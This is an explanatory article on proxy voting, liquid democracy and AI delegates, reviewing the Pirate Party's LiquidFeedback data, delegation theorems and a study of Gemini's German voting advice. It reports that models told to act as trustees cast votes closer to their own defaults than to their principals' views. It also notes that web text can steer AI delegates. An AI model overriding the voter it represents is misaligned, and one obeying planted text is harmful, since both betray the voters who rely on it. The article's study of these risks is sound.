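# Proxy voting and liquid democracy with AI systems as the proxies

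## What it means to hand over a vote

In proxy voting, one person casts a vote on another person's behalf. Shareholders have long used it at company meetings, and several countries allow it in public elections. Liquid democracy is a related but looser arrangement, in which people can give their votes to others, who can pass them on again. Voting advice applications are websites that compare a user's opinions with the parties' positions. In each of these, a person hands over part of the work of voting. Researchers and companies have begun to give that work to AI systems, from chatbots that explain a ballot to software agents that vote for their owners.

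The principal is the person whose vote or voting decision is handed over, and the proxy is whoever casts the vote for the principal. An AI delegate is an AI system that votes for a particular person or group, or recommends how they should vote.

### Proxies, transferable votes and voting advice

A proxy in a British election carries out another voter's decision. Under the government's guidance, *Voting by proxy*, someone who will be away on polling day may ask another registered voter to vote in their place, and has to tell that person which candidate or referendum outcome to choose.

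In the Netherlands, a voter who is ill can fill in the form on the back of the polling card and give it to a neighbour. Roughly one Dutch voter in ten votes by proxy. The interior minister told parliament in a written answer that 991,649 proxy votes were cast in the October 2025 general election (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Tijs van den Brink (CDA)*, 2026). The minister also cited a 2024 survey in which 54% of people who had given a proxy said they would not otherwise have voted. The system's weakness is that the ballot is secret, so the voter can't check how the neighbour voted. Some people also solicit proxies, which is an offence. In January 2026 the maximum sentence for it rose from one month in prison to six.

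In liquid democracy, voters can hand over the decision as well. Valsangiacomo's *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* sets out the usual rules. Every citizen has one vote on each issue and can either cast it or transfer it to someone they trust, choosing different people for different topics. Those people may transfer it again. The original voter can take it back at any time, and whoever finally votes casts all the votes they have received plus their own. Google's staff used such a system internally. In an example from The Register's *Google bods reform DEMOCRACY in coconut or vitamin water quandry* (2015), an employee could let a colleague vote on cafeteria food but keep their own vote on computer hardware.

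Votes can pass through long chains of delegation. In an example from *Votiverse* (2026), a design for a voting platform, Alex passes a vote on finance to Beth, who passes hers and Alex's to Carlos. Carlos then votes with a weight of three, though Alex may never have met him. Because nothing stops a popular person from collecting votes, the computer scientist Bryan Ford warned of "accidental dictators" in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018). His example was a professor who gathered a large share of the votes in the German Pirate Party's trials.

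A voting advice application leaves both the decision and the ballot with the voter. For Germany's 2025 federal election, for example, the Wahl-O-Mat asked users whether they agreed or disagreed with 38 political statements, then compared their answers with the policies of all the parties standing (*Bundestag election*, 2025). Such sites have spread to more than 80 countries since the 1980s, according to Garzia, Marschall and colleagues. Ford argued that people who used them were already delegating to an algorithm, and cited a 2012 survey in which 20 to 40% of the electorate in several European countries had used one. He worried that small design choices can change the advice and that few users could notice.

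### How a language model comes to stand for one voter

Most AI delegates run on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers called parameters whenever it predicts badly. They then train it further on examples of good answers until it responds to questions and follows written instructions. A chatbot is such a model with a chat interface. The model learns a great deal from this training about how voters in general talk and think, but nothing about the particular voter it is supposed to represent.

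An AI proxy needs information about the voter, and the easiest way to supply it is to write it down. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models a short biography of a voter and a policy proposal, and asked for a reason and a yes or no. They tried five wordings of the request, because a model's answer can change with the phrasing. A developer can also include the voter's past answers in the prompt, so that the model can generalise from actual choices. The most laborious method is further training, which adjusts the model's parameters until it reproduces recorded choices. One person rarely supplies enough of those, so a developer may have to train on many people's answers together. Voters can read a written profile of themselves and correct its mistakes, but they can't do the same with a few million altered parameters.

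### How much to hand over

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would read and vote on every bill. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. That freedom comes in roughly four degrees, which are easiest to see in a small case, such as a town voting on a new tram line.

A voter who hands over the least asks the system only for information, such as what the line would cost and which streets it would take, then decides and votes. At the next degree, the system also recommends a vote, for instance by saying that someone with this voter's views on taxes and traffic should vote no. Voting advice applications do this, and so do chatbots when people ask them whom to support, as some did before the 2026 United States midterms. The voter hands over more with a default vote, where the system enters a no and notifies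 the voter, and the no stands unless the voter changes it before the poll closes. In *Votiverse*, human delegates have this role, and their vote counts only if the voter who appointed them does not vote. At the last degree, the system casts the vote without review, and the voter finds out afterwards or not at all.

A recommendation differs from a default in what happens when the voter does nothing. Ignoring a recommendation means not voting, while ignoring a default means the default is cast as the voter's vote. A town that adopted defaults could therefore report very high turnout on a question that hardly anyone had thought about. The distinction between a default and an unreviewed vote is clear in principle but much less clear in practice, because a right to override protects only the voters who check. Lavi argues for giving citizens agents because they cannot form an opinion on every bill,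 or even find the time to vote on each one, but citizens in that position will not check the agent's work on every bill either.

### Delegates and trustees

However much a voter hands over, there is still the question of how the representative should use it. The classic statement is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to the British parliament. Bristol had been arguing about whether voters could bind their members with instructions. Burke's fellow member for the city thought they could, and Burke disagreed. He accepted that voters' wishes should carry great weight and that a member should put their interest before his own. But he argued that a representative also owes them his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He saw legislation as a matter of reasoning, and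 thought it made no sense for people three hundred miles away to fix the conclusion before anyone had heard the arguments.

Burke held the trustee model of representation, in which the representative uses judgement about what serves the represented. His colleague held something close to the delegate model, in which the representative does what the represented say they want. (Despite the name, an AI delegate may follow either model.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought it a mistake to pick one. In her view, representatives need room to act on their own understanding, voters need the power to judge them for it, and the reasons a representative gives for going against the voters' wishes matter a good deal.

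With a language model the choice between delegate and trustee can come down to a few lines of instructions, and Fulay and colleagues measured what those lines do. They had GPT-4o invent a hundred American voters and asked four models to vote for them. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, in one version, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off that person would be after a yes and after a no, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the scores for each option as

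U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the vote went to the option with the larger total. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the distant years count. The researchers also recorded each model's default, meaning its answer when it had no voter to represent.

On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, GPT-4o's votes matched its own default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee considering the long term. For Claude Sonnet, the figure rose from 57% to 72%. The shift mostly affected people who already disagreed with the models. Across the models, votes cast for Republican profiles matched the default 19% of the time under delegate instructions and nearly 62% under trustee instructions, while the rate for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%.

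The argument for the trustee is that its votes also moved towards the experts on questions where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions. This is weaker support than it seems, because every model's default on those questions was already the expert position. The shift could therefore reflect either better judgement or more of the model's own opinion. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether a vote had served them, and developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. The percentages may well not carry over to real voters or newer models. The shift towards the model's own opinion very likely will, because a model that has to judge what is good for someone must get its idea of what is good from somewhere.

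### Fidelity, homogenization, capture and accountability

Fidelity is how often an AI delegate votes as its principal would have voted. It is a delegate-model measure, since it counts a trustee's vote as a failure even when the trustee overrules its principal for good reason. It can also overstate how well a program represents individual voters. If 80 people in 100 favour the tram line, a program that votes yes for everybody has a fidelity of 80% but votes wrongly for every opponent. A human proxy can misjudge a friend too, but the friend chose that proxy and knows the proxy's leanings. An AI delegate belongs to a company that trained it before the voter used it, and it already has default opinions when the voter starts using it.

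Homogenization means that many voters receive the same judgement, with the same errors, because their delegates share a model or its sources. This can make the majority less accurate even when the shared judgement is better than each voter's own. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead follow one adviser who is right 70% of the time, each vote is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* draws the same lesson for human experts, concluding that people should delegate sparingly even to the right ones because each delegation removes an independent source of information. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, reports that participants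 in those experiments delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted and did worse than under plain majority voting.

The law can cap the number of people a human proxy votes for. A British voter may act for two other people, or for four if at least two of them are registered abroad, according to the guidance in *Voting as a proxy for someone else*. Software can be copied without limit, so a cap on each copy would do little, because a million voters could each have a private delegate running the same model.

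Capture happens when someone other than the principal gains control over how a delegate votes or advises. A Dutch proxy hunter has to work on voters one at a time, but one well-placed web page might reach a great many AI delegates. A language model reads whatever it is given, including text written to steer it, and does not reliably distinguish material it should consider from instructions it should follow. Lavi concedes that agents which take their information from digital media would be open to large and fast manipulation, and suggests that citizens might pick their agents' sources, which would help to the extent that they pick well. It would not stop the company that owns the model from changing it for everyone overnight. Fulay and colleagues expect that risk to grow if AI systems move towards the trustee role, because more of each decision would then come from the model's provider.

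Accountability concerns who answers for the vote. Burke answered for his, because by 1780 his voters in Bristol were so discontented that he could not have won again, and he withdrew from the poll. Voters can't remove a language model this way. A principal can switch it off, much as a voter in a liquid democracy can take back a delegation, but must first notice that something has gone wrong. In *Google Votes*, Steve Hardt and Lia Lopes (2015) describe a system they built at Google around what they called the golden rule of liquid democracy, which is that people who give their vote away can see how it is used.

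Software can log everything it does, so it is easy to see how an AI proxy voted, but harder to find out why. People who mark a ballot decide for themselves how their preferences count, whereas an AI system infers those preferences by steps that are hard to interpret. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises this objection to replacing votes with such inferences. Ford wanted voting tools to run on public code that anyone could inspect, with published figures on how many people used each one. The usage figures would be as valuable for language models as for other tools, but public code would reveal less about them, because a model's behaviour lies in its parameters and an inspector cannot read a political leaning off them line by line. If the tram line fails by a handful of votes and the delegates turn out to have misread what their principals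 wrote about traffic, the voters who wrote the profiles, the firm that built the voting service and the firm that trained the model can each blame someone else.

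## The German Pirate Party's experiment with transferable votes

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for new copyright laws and free access to information, ran what was then the largest trial of liquid democracy. In May 2010 it adopted LiquidFeedback, a free program in which members could propose policies, debate them and vote. The party used the results to learn what its members wanted, for example when preparing for a party congress.

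### How a delegation worked

Any member could make a proposal, and other members could submit alternatives. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one member who wants to cut carbon emissions by subsidising wind turbines and another who wants to subsidise solar fields instead. LiquidFeedback grouped competing proposals into a single issue and filed each issue under one of 22 policy areas. A proposal went to a vote only if enough members supported it first.

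Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on one issue. A narrower delegation overrode a broader one, so a member might leave most votes to one colleague but give environmental policy to another. Delegates could pass on the votes they received. The software added up each person's voting weight separately for every issue, so the same person could have a weight of 80 on copyright and one on transport.

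A member could withdraw a delegation at any time, or suspend it for a single issue by voting on that issue directly. If Alex delegated to Beth and Beth delegated to Carlos, Carlos lost both votes when Beth withdrew her delegation.

LiquidFeedback had no secret ballot. It recorded every vote and showed it to the other members so that they could check on their delegates. The party let members vote under pseudonyms, and they argued heatedly about how open the system should be. Critics concerned about data protection objected that the software built up a lasting record of each person's political opinions. Pseudonyms give little protection against this, since someone who has voted on hundreds of proposals and written a few is fairly easy to recognise. Supporters of real names argued that members ought to know who was using their votes, and that one person could run two accounts under two pseudonyms.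 Open voting, whether under real names or pseudonyms, also helps vote buyers check that the people they paid voted as agreed.

### What the voting records show

Kling and colleagues analysed the party's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013. The system had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters held only their own vote, and only 38 ever held more than 100 delegations. The researchers called the most powerful members super-voters. Delegations became more concentrated over the years, and pairs of members who delegated to each other on different topics became rarer.

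Members do not seem to have chosen delegates mainly for their opinions. Before a delegation, the member and the future delegate had voted the same way on 61% of the proposals on which both had voted, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. If that agreement did not improve afterwards, delegates voted as their delegators would have only a little more often than a coin toss would. The median member who received delegations voted 64 times, compared with eight times for the median voter overall.

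The researchers counted the votes that each super-voter could have decided alone, then the votes in which that person's weight reversed the result. On average, super-voters reversed about one result for every three they could have reversed. They sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did. Removing all delegated votes from the count left 84.9% of the results unchanged.

Super-voters also kept proposals passing. Members' approval rate fell from about 80% on their first votes to below half after hundreds of votes. Proposals typically needed two-thirds support, so hardly any would have passed if everyone had become that critical. With delegated votes counted, approval settled at about 70%. The researchers suggested that super-voters felt social pressure not to block a proposal single-handedly.

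A voter's power to decide results can differ from their share of the votes, and the standard measures of that power did badly on the Pirate Party's data. Suppose three people hold five, four and one votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the ten. The person with four votes is no more powerful than the person with one, because each can win only by joining the person with five. The Banzhaf index accounts for this by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without a given voter. Here it gives 3/4 to the largest holder and 1/4 to each of the others. The index understated how often the party's super-voters could decide a vote, because it assumes that support for a proposal is as likely to be low as high. The party's votes tended to land near the two-thirds threshold, where a block of votes can easily tip the result.

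The findings are reassuring about the super-voters' behaviour, but less so about the system. Removing delegated votes from the count does not reveal how the people who delegated would have voted. Delegated weight also counted while members were deciding which proposals reached the ballot, and the final results don't show that influence. Kling and colleagues saw no reason to assume that the super-voters' restraint would last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts their evidence but still favours a more even spread of power. It proposes that voters name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can choose among them to keep the largest delegated weight down. After the 2011 party congress, many Pirate Party members questioned whether a system with super-voters was democratic at all, and many stopped using it.

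### Why better delegates can make a worse majority

The Pirate Party data can't show whether delegation led to good decisions, because most political proposals have no agreed right answer. Theorists get round this by assuming that one exists. Take again the 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right about 98% of the time, a figure that comes from adding up the chances of every result with at least 51 correct votes:

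P = Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. On average 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority goes wrong only when the number falls roughly two standard deviations short.

If they all delegate to one person who is right 80% of the time, the group is also right only 80% of the time, because nobody is left to outvote the delegate when the delegate is wrong. Spreading the votes evenly over three such delegates, each judging independently, raises the figure to 90%. It takes nine to get back to 98%.

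Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether a sensible delegation rule could avoid the problem. They had the Pirate Party in mind, and quoted *Der Spiegel*'s remark that the vote of its Bamberg professor "was like a decree". In their model, each voter i is right with probability pᵢ and knows some of the other voters. Voter i approves of an acquaintance j if pⱼ > pᵢ + α, where α is a fixed margin of zero or more. Voters delegate only to acquaintances they approve of. This assumption is generous to liquid democracy, since nobody delegates to a worse judge than themselves.

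A delegation mechanism is a rule that sets each voter's chances of delegating to each approved acquaintance or voting directly. It is local if those chances depend only on who the voter's acquaintances are and which of them the voter approves of. "Pick an approved acquaintance at random" is a local rule. "Pick one who holds fewer than fifty votes" is not, because the voter would have to know what other people had done. The gain of a mechanism M on a network G is

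gain(M, G) = P_M(G) − P_D(G),

the probability that the group is right under M minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes directly. The researchers asked for two properties:

- Positive gain: there is some fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, the mechanism gains at least γ on at least one network.
- Do no harm: for any ε > 0, however small, the mechanism never loses more than ε on any network, once the number of voters is large enough.

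Both requirements are modest, but Kahng and colleagues proved that no local mechanism can satisfy both. Their simplest example of harm is a network in which everyone knows the same person, who is right with probability 4/5, while everyone else is right with probability 2/3. As the electorate grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to succeed. If everyone delegates to that person, the success rate stays at 4/5, so the gain from delegation approaches −1/5.

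The proof shows that this cannot be fixed by rules such as telling people not to delegate when they approve of only one acquaintance. A mechanism with positive gain must sometimes tell people to delegate, say with probability ρ when they approve of k of their m acquaintances. In a large network, a great many voters may each have m acquaintances and approve of the same k people. None of them can see that the others are in the same position, so each delegates with probability ρ, and those k people become super-voters who hold a large number of votes. Kahng and colleagues then add voters outside this cluster, with their competence set so that direct voting would almost certainly succeed, but under delegation the group fails if all k super-voters are wrong. If each super-voter is right with probability p, the probability that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ. With three super-voters who are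 each right 60% of the time, this probability is 6.4%, and adding more voters does not reduce it.

The theorem does not apply to a central system with access to all the delegations. Kahng and colleagues designed one that caps how many votes anyone can receive, and proved that it has both properties under mild assumptions about the voters' competence.

### How people would have to delegate

The theorem concerns the worst possible network. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines typical networks instead. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, is a fuller version with experiments. In their model, anyone may delegate to anyone, and chance determines who delegates. One function sets how likely a voter of a given competence is to delegate, and another sets how strongly that voter favors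 delegates of each level of competence. The model counts everyone in a delegation loop as wrong, which is harsher than LiquidFeedback's approach of ignoring loops.

Liquid democracy then does no harm, with high probability, under two conditions. The largest weight must become a vanishing share of the electorate as the number of voters n grows. Delegation must also raise the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of n,

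Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≥ cn for some constant c > 0,

where wᵢ is voter i's weight, or zero if voter i has delegated. The 101 voters who all choose one delegate easily meet the condition on competence, since the expected number of correct votes rises from 60.6 to 80.8. They fail the condition on weight as badly as anyone could. For positive gain there must also be cases where direct voting would on average leave the correct side short of half the votes and delegation would lift it above half.

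The researchers proved that several patterns of behaviour satisfy these conditions. In one, each voter delegates with a fixed probability below 1 to a random person who is more competent. In another, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose a delegate without regard to competence. In a third, voters favour competent delegates but do not always choose someone more competent than themselves. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether real people, left to themselves, give their votes to the same few delegates.

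Berinsky and colleagues tested this with 168 people in six groups whose members already knew one another. For each of several topics, such as recognising landmarks or predicting football results, participants decided before seeing the eight questions whether to answer them or name someone in the group to answer for them. Afterwards they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting by the same people.

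Participants delegated on 505 of 1,096 occasions, and less accurate participants delegated more often. On the fitted curve, someone who is right 43% of the time has about a 60% chance of delegating, compared with 36% for someone who is right 88% of the time. People also tended to choose competent delegates. The researchers found a worrying concentration of votes in only one of the 32 cases they checked, though in one experiment more than half the votes went to a single person. This is decent evidence that people who know each other can find good delegates, but weaker evidence that groups decide better as a result, because, as *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) points out, the improvement over majority voting was not statistically significant.

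### Experiments on delegating too much

Mooers, Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues ran the experiments in which people delegated far more often than theory recommends. They also proved a result in favour of delegation. It assumes that everyone wants the group to be right, everyone knows who the experts are, and the other voters' information ranges from nearly worthless to almost as good as an expert's. Under these assumptions, any finite group with at least two non-experts has a pattern of delegation that beats majority voting and that no voter could improve on by acting differently. However, this pattern usually involves little delegation.

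In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, had to work out whether a prize was in a green box or a purple one. Each received a hint and learned how reliable it was. An expert's hint was right 70% of the time, and everyone else's between 50% and 70%. Groups had either five members, including one expert, or fifteen, including three. Non-experts could vote or hand their vote to an expert chosen at random. In other rounds they could vote or abstain, which also gives better-informed people more influence but doesn't give anyone extra votes.

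In the group of five, a non-expert should delegate only when their hint is less than about 54% reliable, which would happen roughly one time in five. The group would then be right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everyone voted and 70% if everyone delegated. In the group of fifteen, people should delegate about 16% of the time, which would raise accuracy from 83.2% to 84.3%. Even optimal delegation would therefore have helped only a little. Participants actually delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but their abstention rate was close to the theoretical optimum.

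Delegation did worse than majority voting in three of the four comparisons, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant, partly because both methods usually gave the same answer. The researchers therefore used the recorded choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at decisions where the methods disagreed. Majority voting was right more often in about 70% of the simulations for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. In groups of five, the most common result was that the majority was right in 54% of the disputed decisions and delegation in 46%.

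The researchers suspected that giving people probabilities encouraged them to delegate. Someone with a 55% hint who hears that the expert has a 70% hint naturally compares the two, and may forget that everyone else could be delegating too. Delegating would be correct if only those two people were involved. The second experiment therefore gave no probabilities. It showed 550 people recruited online a cloud of 300 moving dots for one second and asked whether the few that moved together were going left or right. The experts were the top fifth on recent rounds, but were only slightly more accurate than the rest, at 63% against 58% in the easier version.

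People still delegated much more than they abstained, and their own accuracy hardly predicted whether they would delegate. Majority voting did better in 87% of simulations with groups of five, 97% with groups of fifteen and 95% with a group of 125. The participants were strangers and the experimenters chose the experts for them, so the result is weak evidence of how well people pick delegates. It does suggest that having good delegates is not enough if too many people delegate.

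### What an AI delegate changes

Ford describes liquid democracy as a way to approximate direct democracy while allowing for the limits on people's time. Those limits also help to spread votes among delegates, because few delegates can follow every subject. The Pirate Party's members voted on proposals in 3,565 issues. An AI delegate could read all the proposals in every policy area, which would give its users less reason to choose different delegates for different topics or to vote directly. Some of the theory that favours liquid democracy depends on people continuing to vote directly. When voters delegate only to someone more competent, the theoretical limit on how many votes one delegate can hold depends on a fixed share of voters keeping their own votes. If everyone who knows of a more competent voter delegates, the most competent voter ends up with all the votes.

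An AI system can also hold any number of delegations. In the favourable models, any one person's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. But if a tenth of voters appoint the same AI system as their proxy, it holds a tenth of the votes however large the electorate is, and the condition on weight fails. Kahng's theorem does not directly cover this case either. In the journal version of their paper, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) classify as non-local a rule under which everyone who approves of one universally known voter delegates to that voter, and a famous chatbot would be in much the same position as that voter.

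Even a little delegation can make the majority less accurate. Suppose some of the 101 voters follow one AI system that is right 80% of the time, while the others vote for themselves and are each right 60% of the time. With 10 followers, the majority is right about 96% of the time, slightly less often than with none. With 20, it is right about 87% of the time. With 40, it is right 80% of the time, the same as if everybody had delegated, because the remaining voters almost never outvote the system when it is wrong.

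These figures assume that the system casts the same vote for all its followers. Personal AI delegates could instead each base their votes on their own principal's views. On questions of value, they might well represent people better than the Pirate Party's delegates, who agreed with their principals only 61% of the time. On questions of fact, separate delegates help only if their mistakes are independent.

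*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when votes are correlated. In its model, people choose delegates before some public event, such as a misleading report, that makes some voters more reliable and others less. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whether or not a report is accurate, while the available delegates are right 95% of the time if it is accurate and 35% of the time if it is misleading. If the two cases are equally likely, the delegates average 65%, so they look like the better choice. But in a large electorate, direct voting would almost always reach the right answer, while a majority of many such delegates would fail nearly every time the report was misleading, or about half the time overall. Spreading the votes among more delegates would not help, because the same report misleads them all. Copies of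 a language model could fail together in this way if they relied on the same false web page, which is one reason it matters that chatbots gave the same answer before Japan's 2026 election.

Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who are better judges both when the report is accurate and when it is not. This requires knowing how each delegate performs in each case, and the researchers leave open how to find this out.

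A chain of delegation can also end in a model without anyone recording it. Suppose that Carlos, at the end of Alex and Beth's chain, asks a chatbot and votes as it recommends. The software still credits Carlos with all three votes. If fifty other delegates consult the same chatbot, the records show 51 people with modest weights, and a study like Kling's would find no super-voter among them. A cap on delegations would not stop this either. Kling and colleagues thought that the Pirate Party's super-voters behaved responsibly partly because members could see their votes and take back their delegations. Alex can still take back the vote and give it to someone else, but this changes little if the new delegate asks the same chatbot.

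## Germany's 2025 election: a chatbot against a voting advice application

A voter who asks a chatbot which party to support is using it as a voting advice application, though it wasn't designed as one. Germany is a good place to compare the two because the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, has run since 2002 and its method is public. In November 2026, William Atkinson and Paul Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, used survey answers from voters in the 2025 federal election to test whether Google's Gemini could do the same job.

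### How the Wahl-O-Mat matches voters to parties

The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a government body, runs the Wahl-O-Mat. *In use millions of times*, by the site's designer 3pc, describes how each edition is prepared. About three months before an election, the bpb brings together 20 to 25 young and first-time voters, who draft 80 to 100 policy statements with experts' help. Each party answers every statement with agree, neutral or disagree. Political scientists check the answers and ask parties to revise any that look wrong. A second workshop then picks 38 statements that cover the main issues and divide the parties. In 2025 the editorial process involved 36 people, but only the parties supplied the answers and the reasons for them, according to the bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025).

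A party can therefore present itself as more moderate than it is, within the limits the checkers allow. Party-Check, a tool for the March 2026 state election in Rhineland-Palatinate, instead uses a survey of political scientists to place the parties, as described in Rhine-Main Universities' *RMU scientists develop Wahl-O-Mat alternative “Party-Check” for state elections in Rhineland-Palatinate*.

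The bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) describes the scoring rule. A party earns two points if its answer is the same as the user's, one point if only one of the two answers is neutral, and none if the answers are opposed. Users can give a statement double weight or skip it, which excludes it from the score. The match is the party's points as a share of the maximum. In the worked example, the user skips two of the 38 statements and gives double weight to seven, so the maximum is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86. The closest party earns 54 points, a match of 62.8%.

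Anyone can redo this calculation on paper and spot the rule's quirks. For example, a user who answers "neutral" to everything matches every party by at least 50%, because a neutral answer always earns at least half the points.

### Who uses the advice and what it changes

The Wahl-O-Mat was used 25.9 million times before the 2025 election, according to Marschall (2025) in *Der Wahl-O-Mat im Lichte der Bundestagswahl 2025*. The number of users was smaller, since many people go through it more than once. In *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026) examined surveys from 48 elections in 15 countries. A 60-year-old was about 20 percentage points less likely than a 30-year-old to have used a voting advice application. People with a university-level education were about 20 points more likely to have used one than people with only primary schooling, and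 high political interest added about 15 points. The gaps by age and interest have narrowed, but the users are still mostly people who could have managed without the tools.

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz pooled 22 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* and found that users' odds of voting were 87% higher than non-users'. The difference fell to 24% in experiments where researchers randomly chose whom to encourage to use the tools, and the margin of error included no effect. The figure for changing one's vote fell from 44% to 4%. Much of the apparent effect probably comes from the kind of person who seeks out voting advice, which makes it hard to measure what the tools do.

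Larger experiments since then have found no effect on turnout but some effect on votes. *Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) studied 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France before the 2024 European elections and invited half of them to use a voting advice application. The invitation made no measurable difference to whether they voted, what they knew about politics or how often they switched parties. The researchers also compared parties that narrowly came top of a user's list with parties that narrowly missed. Coming top raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points.

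In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues followed more than 3,000 British voters through the 2024 general election and recorded the advice each received. Preferences moved towards the recommended parties, and the advice affected how undecided people voted. When the researchers only counted how many people had changed their minds, as most earlier experiments had, they found no effect. That count does not show whether people switched towards the party recommended to them, and it misses cases where the advice confirmed a voter's existing choice.

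### A formula for the best match

If people tend to follow a chatbot's top recommendation, how it chooses that recommendation matters a lot. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) argue that chatbots could reach voters that existing tools miss, because people already have them on their phones and can talk to them in ordinary language. Developers often discourage their models from recommending candidates, but the models in the study usually recommended one when pressed.

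To judge the advice, they used a standard formula for congruence, the match between a voter and a party:

congruenceⱼ = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on the same issue, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. Perfect agreement gives zero, and every disagreement pushes the score further below zero, by more if the voter cares about the issue. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. An invented voter and two invented parties might look like this:

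| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (11 = lower taxes, fewer services) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Immigration (11 = most restrictive) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Climate (11 = economic growth first) | 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Party A scores −(2×2 + 5×2 + 3×1) = −17, and Party B scores −(2×1 + 5×3 + 3×2) = −23. The formula recommends Party A, even though Party B is closer on taxes, because the voter cares most about immigration. If this voter had chosen Party B, switching to Party A would raise congruence by 6 points.

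The Wahl-O-Mat works on the same principle but covers many more issues and allows only coarser answers. It can't distinguish someone who wants slightly less immigration from someone who wants almost none if both agree with the same statement.

### What Gemini recommended

The voters came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a survey taken after the 2025 election. Atkinson and Saproza kept the 6,022 of its 7,337 respondents who said they had voted. The survey had asked for their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change against economic growth, and how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers uploaded these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 respondents and asked it to fill in the party each person should support with their party vote, which Germans cast alongside a separate vote for a local candidate. They left out personal details such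 as age and education, and told Gemini to return party names without comment.

For comparison, the researchers built an "expert model" that applied the congruence formula to seven parties and always chose the one with the highest score. The parties' positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on numerical scales.

For just over half of the sample, Gemini's advice was a better match than the respondent's actual vote. For just over a third, it named the party they had voted for, and for just over 12%, its advice was a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini agreed with the expert model for 68% of respondents.

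The gains were larger for people who knew less about politics to begin with. After Atkinson and Saproza controlled for which party people voted for, the predicted gain was 43% higher for the least politically interested respondents than for the most interested, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated.

Gemini usually recommended a party on the same side of politics as the expert model did, but often a different party. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, whereas the expert model chose it for 19 to 20%, and just under 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model, and mostly recommended the centre-left SPD in its place. It hardly ever suggested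 the BSW, a small party that is difficult to place on the left or right.

When Atkinson and Saproza ran the whole sample again, each party's share was almost identical, though 15% of respondents got a different party the second time. The tilt is therefore systematic, but a voter who asks twice may well get different answers.

### What the congruence gain means

The finding that advice improved the match for half the voters is less impressive than it sounds, because Atkinson and Saproza measured the match on the same three issues they had given Gemini, while the voters had been free to consider anything. Almost any adviser that relied on those three answers would do well on this test. The expert model can't do worse than Gemini for anyone, because by definition it picks the party with the highest score. The study therefore shows that Gemini can roughly imitate a simple formula that is free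 and instant and gives the same answer every time.

Voters also have good reasons to choose a party that scores badly on three issues. They may trust its candidate for chancellor, want to punish the parties in government, or care most about Ukraine or pensions. Some who want much less immigration would still never vote for the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and say that a gain in congruence does not mean a voter would have been better off.

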